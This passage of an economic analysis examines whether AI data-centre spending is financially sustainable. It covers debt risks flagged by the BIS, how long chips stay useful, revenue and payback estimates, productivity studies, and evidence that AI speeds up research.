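The BIS also worried that the same asset might secure more than one loan. Suppose chips worth $100 million back two loans of $80 million each, and both lenders think they have first claim. If the borrower fails and the chips sell for $60 million, the lenders must divide that between claims of $160 million. The BIS named no case of this happening. American lenders can register their claims on equipment, which makes it difficult to pledge the same chips twice. It is easier to give one lender a claim on the chips, another a claim on the company that owns them and a third a claim on the rent. All three claims then depend on the same tenant,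 much as the layers of Insull's holding companies depended on the same electricity bills.

### How long AI chips stay useful

Meta has sold bonds that mature in 2065, and Alphabet has sold a 100-year bond, according to *AI's debt bill* (Rijo, 2026). These terms are far longer than any chip is expected to last. That matters little for these two companies, because the whole company is liable for the debt and advertising revenue can cover the interest. A neocloud has no comparable business, so it needs to repay its loans before its chips lose their value.

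Kshirsagar puts the useful life of an AI chip at one to three years. *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap* (2025), a draft paper on a Georgetown University website, makes the same case at greater length. It argues that chips wear out quickly, citing an unnamed Google architect who said that those in heavy use last one to two years, or three at most. It also argues that chips soon become obsolete, since Nvidia's GB200 runs AI models four to five times as fast as the H100 from two years earlier.

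Companies assume a longer life for servers in their accounts. Alphabet uses six years. In 2025 Amazon shortened the life of some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development, while Meta lengthened the life of its own to five and a half. The two companies buy similar equipment, so their opposite changes suggest that nobody knows how long it will last.

The draft's example is a company that spends $50 billion a year on computing hardware. If the hardware lasts three years, each year's purchases depreciate by $16.7 billion a year, but a company that assumes six years records only $8.3 billion and reports the other $8.3 billion as profit.

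The effect is larger than the draft's estimate, at least for a while, because each year's purchases add to those of the year before. Profit is overstated by $8.3 billion in the first year, $16.7 billion in the second and $25 billion in the third. The overstatement then shrinks and disappears by the sixth year, when the company records $50 billion of depreciation a year either way. For an industry spending $300 billion a year, half of it on hardware, the overstatement totals $150 billion over the first three years, twice the draft's figure of $75 billion. If spending keeps growing, as it has, the gap does not close. None of this affects free cash flow, which counts the full price of a chip when the company pays it.

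The evidence that AI chips have a useful life of three years or less is weak. The evidence on wear comes from one anonymous engineer, and a chip that is slower than the newest model can still earn money. Suppose an old chip uses 10 cents of electricity an hour, and a new one does five times the work and rents for $5 an hour. A customer should be willing to pay up to $1 an hour for the old chip, which leaves its owner 90 cents an hour after electricity, or about $7,900 a year if it is always rented. The old chip's rent would have to fall by 90% before it made sense to switch it off.

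An owner who had paid $30,000 for that chip would need almost four years to recover the cost, so a chip can be worth running and still have been a bad investment. Scarce electricity can also shorten a chip's useful life. If a new chip uses twice the power but does five times the work, a data centre that cannot get more power should replace the old one.

### What a newcomer could do with the remains

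The Georgetown draft argues that an AI bust would not help newcomers the way cheap fibre did in the 2000s. By the time the owners of today's chips ran into trouble, the chips would be two or three generations old, and established companies would be running new ones. Customers would also stay with their existing suppliers, because switching takes months.

The rental example suggests that this is too pessimistic about the chips. If a bust halved all rents, the old chip would earn 40 cents an hour after electricity, or about $3,500 a year. Its first owner could not recover $30,000 at that rate, but a newcomer that bought it for $5,000 at a bankruptcy sale would recover its money in less than 18 months. Old chips might also become obsolete more slowly in a bust, because they would face less competition if companies stopped buying new ones. They would be more useful for running existing models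 than for training one to beat the leaders, so they would help a cheap supplier of AI services more than a new AI lab.

The draft's argument about customers is stronger, though it assumes that models had nearly stopped improving. They kept improving quickly in 2026, which gives customers a reason to switch.

A bust would also leave buildings, power equipment and cooling systems as well as chips. Aldasoro and colleagues assumed a ratio that puts the building at a quarter of a data centre's cost. McKinsey estimates that computing hardware accounts for 60%, power and cooling for 25% and construction for 15%. On those figures, roughly 25–40% of the money buys things that could outlast several generations of chips. The five hyperscalers' capital spending from 2024 to 2026 comes to about $1.4 trillion, which would imply $350–560 billion of buildings, cooling and power equipment, or somewhat less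 excluding Amazon's warehouses.

A connection to the electricity grid might be the most valuable thing left after a bust, because companies can wait years for one. It is AI's closest equivalent to the trenches dug for fibre-optic cable in the 1990s. A newcomer could take over a site that already had power, but unlike the buyers of old fibre, it would have to pay again for the most expensive part, the chips.

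### How an AI bust could reach other borrowers

If hyperscalers cut their orders, they could probably still pay their own bondholders. The neoclouds, developers and construction firms that depend on those orders would struggle first. In the BIS's account, falling share prices then spread the trouble. When a company's value falls, the gap between what it owns and what it owes shrinks, and lenders want more interest. They may also charge more to companies that have nothing to do with AI.

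If private credit funds lose money on data centres, the small and medium-sized firms that borrow from them could lose access to credit. Even before any bust, ordinary investors were asking some of these funds for their money back, and the BIS reported that some had sold assets to pay them, although they had no obligation to. Funds were still limiting withdrawals in November, according to 樊.

The BIS wrote that shares and corporate bonds rarely fall sharply at the same time, and gave as precedents the financial crisis of 2008 and the "dash for cash" of March 2020, when investors sold almost everything to raise money as the pandemic spread. It wrote that a repricing of risk now could likewise trigger "a corporate credit freeze", but it did not predict one. Constantin's headline overstated this comparison with 2008. Neither precedent followed a boom in a new technology. The 2008 crisis brought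 down large banks and led to years of weak growth, while the bond-market panic of March 2020 eased within weeks, once central banks stepped in.

Banks are financially stronger than they were in 2008, and the Federal Reserve found their capital near record levels. It also estimated that the largest American banks had close to $1 trillion of exposure to big technology companies, data-centre developers, private credit funds and utilities. An AI bust would cost them far less than that, since most utilities would go on paying their debts even if every AI lab closed. Life insurers, high-yield bond funds and private credit funds hold most of the riskier data-centre debt. Losses on that debt would hurt savers and policyholders, but would be less likely than bank losses to stop the payment system.

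Lenders could also end the boom even if AI itself does not disappoint. Brill (2026), in *Who pays for the AI revolution?*, argues that credit may determine the pace of the build-out. He is himself one of the lenders, as a bond manager at the investment firm Invesco. A loss of funding stopped work on the western canals in 1839, when the buyers of state bonds failed to pay and the routes were only half dug. If the bond market closed today, Amazon and Alphabet could cut their spending to what they earn and still build a great deal, but a neocloud with loans falling due might not survive.

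### What the BIS proposed

Most of the BIS's proposals would help the financial system absorb losses. It wants every country to implement Basel III, the international standards for bank capital and liquidity that followed the 2008 crisis, and to resist pressure to loosen bank rules in the name of simplicity. It wants comparable rules for funds and other non-bank lenders. These could include a minimum safety margin when investors borrow against securities, and stricter limits on funds that promise quick withdrawals but hold assets that are slow to sell. It also argues that authorities "cannot respond to risks they cannot see", and asks for detailed reporting of private credit.

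Reporting would help with several of the problems above, including double pledging and leases with undisclosed exit clauses. The other measures deal with what happens after companies overinvest. None would stop a hyperscaler from spending its own profits to keep up with a rival.

Tighter lending rules could slow the race a little by making loans more expensive. In the earlier five-firm example, a charge that added 10% to the cost of every investment would cut the firms' total investment from 3.24 to about 2.68, still well above the level of 1 that maximises their joint profit. Getting them down to 1 would take a charge of 80%. Lending rules would raise only the cost of borrowed money, and by much less than that. They would also hit neoclouds and AI labs hardest, because these depend on outside money, and so might leave the richest companies with fewer rivals.

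The BIS gave competition policy one sentence, saying that it should help spread AI's gains widely instead of letting a few firms keep them. It did not connect this with overinvestment, which such policy could increase or reduce. More competitors in the same contest would spend more in total, but a smaller prize for the winner would give each of them less reason to spend.

Kshirsagar's proposals address the race more directly. He proposes that AI companies adopt common technical standards so that customers could switch models without rebuilding their systems. A company that could not count on keeping the customers it won this year would have less reason to build ahead of its rivals instead of waiting to see how much computing power people will pay for.

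## Whether AI revenue and productivity are catching up with the spending

By the autumn of 2026, AI companies' revenue was far higher than a year earlier. OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter, almost three times what it was a year earlier, as Dina (2026) reports in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. Anthropic filed in October to sell shares to the public and added its third-quarter results a week later. Its revenue for the quarter was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*.

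The table adds the three largest cloud businesses, using growth rates from *AWS Vs. Microsoft Azure Vs. Google Cloud Q3 Earnings Face-Off* (Haranas, 2026) and *AWS growth hits 39%, its fastest in nearly five years* (Bishop, 2026). Figures are in billions of dollars.

| Company | Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | Increase over a year |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 10 | about 6.5 |
| Anthropic | 17 | 15.6 |
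| Amazon (AWS) | 46 | 13 |
| Microsoft (Azure) | 33 | 11 |
| Google Cloud | 31 | 16 |

The revenue column adds up to $137 billion, but customers spent much less than that on AI. The total includes cloud companies' sales of ordinary services such as file storage, and it counts some AI spending twice because the labs pay cloud companies. If a customer pays Anthropic $100 and Anthropic pays Amazon $60 for computing power, the two companies together report $160 of revenue, although the customer spent only $100.

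To remove this overlap, one can assume that all the cloud companies' growth came from AI and subtract what the labs spent on computing. Anthropic's revenue was 1.72 times its computing and infrastructure costs, according to the research firm Sacra, so those costs were about $10 billion. OpenAI's total costs were about $21 billion, and computing might have been three quarters of that. Subtracting both labs' computing costs from the cloud companies' growth of $39 billion leaves about $14 billion from other customers. Adding the labs' own revenue of $27 billion gives about $41 billion in AI revenue for the quarter, or $165 billion a year.

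This estimate could be wrong by tens of billions. It subtracts too much from the three clouds, because the labs also rent from Oracle, CoreWeave and SpaceX, but it also counts some cloud growth that had nothing to do with AI. It leaves out AI's contribution to advertising at Meta and Google, which neither company reports separately.

The two labs' figures are not fully comparable either. Anthropic counts everything customers pay for its models through cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of these sales. Totals for the cloud market may also count some revenue twice. Synergy Research Group now ranks Anthropic and SpaceX among the ten largest cloud infrastructure companies (Haranas, 2026, *Cloud Market Share Q3*), and Anthropic is a customer of several of the others.

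Revenue growth has recently slowed. Anthropic's revenue rose 47% between the second and third quarters, after rising 144% in the previous quarter. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, no higher than it had been two months earlier, and its quarterly performance was nearly 20% below its projections, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026).

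### How much revenue a year of spending needs

The five hyperscalers plan about $795 billion of capex for 2026. Suppose running costs, such as electricity and staff, take 40% of AI revenue and investors want a 10% annual return. Equipment that costs $100 and lasts five years must then earn about $26 a year after running costs, the same as the yearly payment on a five-year $100 loan at 10%, and that requires about $44 of revenue a year.

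The table applies this method to the whole $795 billion. The last column is based on McKinsey's estimate that computing hardware makes up 60% of the total, and on the assumption that everything else lasts 20 years.

| Life of the hardware | Revenue needed each year if everything lasts that long | Revenue needed each year if the rest lasts 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | $763 billion | $520 billion |
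| 3 years | $533 billion | $382 billion |
| 4 years | $418 billion | $313 billion |
| 5 years | $350 billion | $272 billion |
| 6 years | $304 billion | $245 billion |

The margin affects the figures in the table about as much as the life of the chips does. If only 40% of revenue were left after running costs, every figure would be 50% higher.

The same method gives a rough test of the previous year's spending. Capex was $381 billion in 2025, which would take about $130 billion of revenue a year to justify if hardware lasts five years. Over the year to the third quarter of 2026, the labs' quarterly revenue grew by about $22 billion, and other cloud customers added perhaps $14 billion a quarter. Together that is about $145 billion a year, so customers were paying roughly enough to justify what the hyperscalers built in 2025.

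The pass was narrow because the labs must also pay their researchers, and some of their revenue depends on data centres that other companies built. The next tests are much harder, since the 2026 spending requires another $272 billion a year in revenue beyond what supports earlier investment, and the $1,090 billion of spending that Wachter and Wachter estimate for 2027 would require about $373 billion more.

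The consulting firm Bain forecast in September 2025 that by 2030 AI companies would earn $800 billion a year less than they needed. *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap* raised that estimate to more than $1.5 trillion by assuming that chips last one to three years. Estimates of a shortfall depend heavily on such assumptions. For example, if an industry needs $1,000 billion and earns $600 billion, raising the requirement by 40% doubles the shortfall from $400 billion to $800 billion.

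### How fully customers use the data centres

Most long-distance fibre was idle when the telecoms boom ended, but AI data centres were fully rented in late 2026. Amazon, Microsoft and Google were all short of capacity, according to *AWS vs Azure vs Google Cloud* (Sean, 2026). Customers may not be using all the chips they rent, and cloud companies do not publish how much of their AI equipment is working at any moment.

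Prices also point to a shortage. Anthropic bought about $5 billion of computing power under short-term contracts in the third quarter, and wrote in its share prospectus that this cost "significantly more" than power under its multi-year deals. Carriers with too much fibre could not have charged such a premium in 2001. Part of the premium pays for flexibility, but the premium may also mean that suppliers expect prices to fall and so charge less to customers that commit for years.

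The labs were cutting their prices while computing power stayed expensive. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) attributes OpenAI's recovery partly to "aggressive price cuts". Lower prices and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Its revenue per dollar spent on computing fell from $2.08 to $1.72, mainly because of costly short-term contracts.

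#### Order backlogs

Cloud companies also point to their backlogs of orders that customers have contracted for but not yet paid for. Microsoft's backlog for business customers was $625 billion at the end of 2025, and about 45% of it came from OpenAI. Anthropic has committed to spend $895.4 billion, or 13 times its annualized third-quarter revenue, mostly on computing.

An order from a company that is losing money is weaker evidence of demand than use by a company that pays out of its own income. Suppose a lab has revenue of $10 billion a year, spends $20 billion, and orders $300 billion of computing power over six years. It will owe $50 billion a year, which it can pay only if its revenue grows several times over or investors keep making up the difference. The order therefore reflects the lab's forecast and its investors' willingness to bet on it. If OpenAI keeps missing its projections by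 20%, its suppliers will have to find other customers for some of the capacity it ordered.

Some large orders can also be cancelled at short notice. According to the investment site inter.capital, Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, up to $45 billion in all, but either side can leave with 90 days' notice. That means only about $3.75 billion is committed at any time.

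Anthropic's sales are better evidence. More than 11,900 customers each spent at least $100,000 with it over the previous year, and together they provided $26.1 billion, or 74% of its revenue. These customers spent an average of $2.2 million each, so they have presumably checked whether the product is worth it, though some are start-ups that also spend investors' money. OpenAI's revenue covers less than half of its costs, so heavy use shows demand at today's prices but not necessarily at prices that would cover those costs.

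### The estimate that data centres pay for themselves in a year

Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), three economists at the Bank of Italy, reached a much more optimistic conclusion than Bain. In *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, they estimated that a rack of 72 Nvidia chips costs $4.5 million to install, including its share of the land, building, power and cooling. In October 2025, cloud companies charged $6.6 million to $10.1 million a year for such a rack, and running it cost about $0.2 million. At the lowest price, the owner would recover the full cost in about eight months. The economists put the payback period at around a year, with a considerable margin for error.

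If that is right, even a chip that lasts two years is a good investment. But the calculation uses list prices and assumes that customers rent every rack all year. Carpinelli and colleagues acknowledged that they lacked figures for idle time, broken chips, overheads and the discounts that large customers negotiate. If customers pay half the lowest list price on average and rent a rack 60% of the time, the rack brings in about $2 million a year and pays for itself in 2.5 years.

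Company results also suggest a longer payback period. Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft had $288 billion of capital expenditure in 2025, and their annual cloud revenue then rose by about $158 billion. If 60% of that increase was left after running costs, they would need three years to recover the money. The data centres they rent to customers probably recover their cost sooner, because the $288 billion also paid for Amazon's warehouses and the computers behind Google's own services. A three-year payback leaves three years to earn a profit if servers last six years, as Alphabet assumes, but none if Kshirsagar is right that chips last three years at most.

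The owner of a data centre can also recover its money before the AI sector as a whole makes a profit. If OpenAI rents a rack with its investors' money, the owner may recover the rack's cost in a year while OpenAI's shareholders bear the loss. The payback time on a rack therefore measures only the owner's return, while the BIS's question is about the combined profit of the sector.

### Time savings and the wider economy

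Customers will keep paying more for AI only if it helps them produce more. In Chapter I, the BIS cites studies in which AI cut the time for a task by 20–50%. It also cites estimates that AI will raise productivity across the economy by less than 1%. Both can be right, because they measure different things.

Many of the task studies are experiments. In 2023, for example, Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave professionals writing tasks and let a randomly chosen half use ChatGPT, which cut the time they took by about 40%. Because the choice was random, ChatGPT almost certainly caused the difference. But the experiment could not show whether an employer would sell more, or what workers would do with the time they saved. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied a real workplace, following about 5,000 customer-support agents as their company introduced an AI assistant. Agents with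 the assistant resolved about 15% more problems an hour, and the least experienced gained the most.

The estimates for the whole economy are mostly calculations. Daron Acemoglu assumed that AI could affect about 20% of tasks and that using it would be worthwhile in 23% of those within ten years, which makes 4.6% of all tasks. If AI saves 27% of the labour cost of these tasks, and labour is 57% of their total cost, productivity rises by about 0.7% over the decade:

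0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 = 0.007

The result depends most on how many tasks companies hand over to AI. If AI could affect half of all tasks and were worth using in half of those, the same formula would give almost 4% over ten years. Acemoglu based his figures on the AI of 2023, and models can now do software work that takes a skilled person a day or more, so his estimate now looks too low. The formula also leaves out new products and discoveries.

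Acemoglu's 0.7% is a total for ten years, while the median estimate that Aldasoro and colleagues reported in July 2026 was about 0.5 percentage points a year, or roughly 5% over a decade.

The BIS also found that American sectors with more exposure to AI had faster productivity growth and slower employment growth. It measured exposure by the share of data scientists among a sector's workers in 2024. This is only weak evidence that AI was the cause, because sectors that employ many data scientists differ from others in many ways and might have grown faster anyway.

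#### How many people and companies use AI

Surveys from late 2026 show wide but often shallow use:

- About a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). The share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms.
- In the third quarter, 53% of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, and 16% used it daily, as Gallup reported in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026).
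- In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported some effect of AI on operating profit, no more than in the previous survey.

The first two figures differ partly because the Census Bureau counts businesses, so a shop with three workers counts as much as a bank with 100,000, while Gallup counts people. The 16% figure may matter most for revenue, since someone who uses AI a few times a year is unlikely to pay for it.

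McKinsey's result is the most worrying for investors, because the share of companies reporting a benefit from AI would probably rise if AI were quickly becoming profitable for its users. The result relies on managers' own judgement, however, and does not show whether companies that already benefited now benefit more.

A slow start would also fit the history of earlier technologies. Factories gained little from electricity until they reorganised around it. Aldasoro and colleagues cite research by Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson on a "productivity J-curve". When companies retrain staff and redesign their work, they bear the costs immediately, but official statistics do not count most of the results as investment. Measured productivity therefore looks too low at first and rises later, when the new methods start to produce gains. The economy would benefit from this pattern, but owners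 of chips that are obsolete by then would benefit less.

### AI that helps to do research

Unlike a canal, AI can help to invent things, including better AI. This is the strongest reason to think that the comparison with past booms could fail. The BIS considered this possibility in Box C of Chapter I, where it simulated four scenarios using another model by Rungcharoenkitkul.

| Scenario | Economic growth | Natural rate of interest in 2040 |
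|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Stays at about 2% a year | Unchanged |
| Bounded productivity boost | Settles at a permanently higher rate | Higher |
| Transformative AI | Keeps accelerating as AI improves itself | Higher |
| Demand bottleneck | Rises, then falls below its old trend | Lower than before AI |

(The natural rate is the interest rate that neither speeds up nor slows down the economy.)

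In the transformative scenario, growth no longer depends on how fast people come up with ideas, and workers' share of income falls towards zero. The demand bottleneck also begins with AI replacing workers and income moving to the owners of capital, who spend less of it on goods and services. Companies then see a shrinking market for what further automation could produce, and stop investing in it. None of the four earlier booms is a precedent for investors losing money because a technology replaced too many of the people who buy from the companies using it.

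The BIS gave no probabilities for the scenarios. It cited work by Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek, who argue that human work still limits economic growth, and by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, who argue that the slowest-improving task holds back the rest.

#### Evidence from 2026

The clearest evidence that AI can do original research comes from mathematics. On 6 October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Later that month, its models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. In November, the start-up Physical Superintelligence used an Anthropic model to prove the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about the limits of quantum computers (The Quantum Insider, *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups*, 2026). Computers can check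 many proofs, so AI can make thousands of attempts and keep the ones that work. Drug research lacks this shortcut because researchers still have to test drugs on patients.

The evidence on whether AI is speeding up AI research is more mixed. Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Even if AI did that 26% instantly, the other 74% would take as long as before, so research would be at most about 1.35 times as fast.

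Google DeepMind reported in October that it had seen no significant acceleration in its own progress, and that people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. But in an interview published in late November, the company's Koray Kavukcuoglu said that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains. Epoch AI gave two models thousands of dollars' worth of experiments to invent a training method as good as a recent human one. The better model achieved only 15% of the human method's gain, Epoch AI reported in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026). Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the human method.

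The strongest sign of acceleration is in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. OpenAI published its record of prediction errors on 22 November. The evaluation group METR used it to calculate, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), that the errors had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than between 2022 and 2025. Standard formulas would have predicted a slowdown, so something has improved a great deal, but the data do not separate AI's contribution from that of human researchers. They also cover only one company's models, measured on its own code.

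#### What faster progress would do to returns

Faster progress might not help the companies that own today's chips. If a new method doubled the work each chip can do, their revenue would rise by 41% in the earlier worked example, where a 1% price cut raises sales by about 2%. But if a 1% price cut raised sales by only 0.5%, their revenue would halve, because customers would not want much more AI even at a far lower price.

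Cheaper AI has so far brought in many more customers, so the first case looks more likely for now. If AI can do research, demand for it could keep growing for a long time, because there is no obvious limit to how many experiments a drug company or an AI lab would like to run.

### Why benefits to society may not become profits

OpenAI cannot charge engineers who use its proof about waves, because anyone may use a theorem. It can charge for access to the model that found the proof, but a rival with an equally good model can offer a lower price. If AI saves a law firm $1 million a year and costs $50,000 to run, a single supplier might charge $500,000. Competition between two suppliers with similar models could push the price down towards $50,000, and the law firm or its clients would keep nearly all the benefit.

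By a rough calculation, the hyperscalers could need revenue equal to nearly half the economic gain from AI. If AI raised productivity by 0.5% a year worldwide, the world economy of about $120 trillion would be some $3 trillion a year larger after five years. If the hyperscalers invested $795 billion in each of those years and hardware lasted five years, they would need about $1.4 trillion a year in revenue. The true share would be somewhat lower, because productivity estimates leave out the extra output that comes simply from having more equipment.

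Nordhaus's figure of about 2% covers only innovators' extra profit, while the $1.4 trillion would also have to cover running costs and an ordinary return, so the two are not directly comparable. Still, AI companies would need either much larger productivity gains than the median estimate or unusually strong market power.

The companies would also need the money soon. A drug that AI helps to discover in 2027 may take ten years to reach patients, and by then the companies will have replaced the chips they bought in 2026 at least once.
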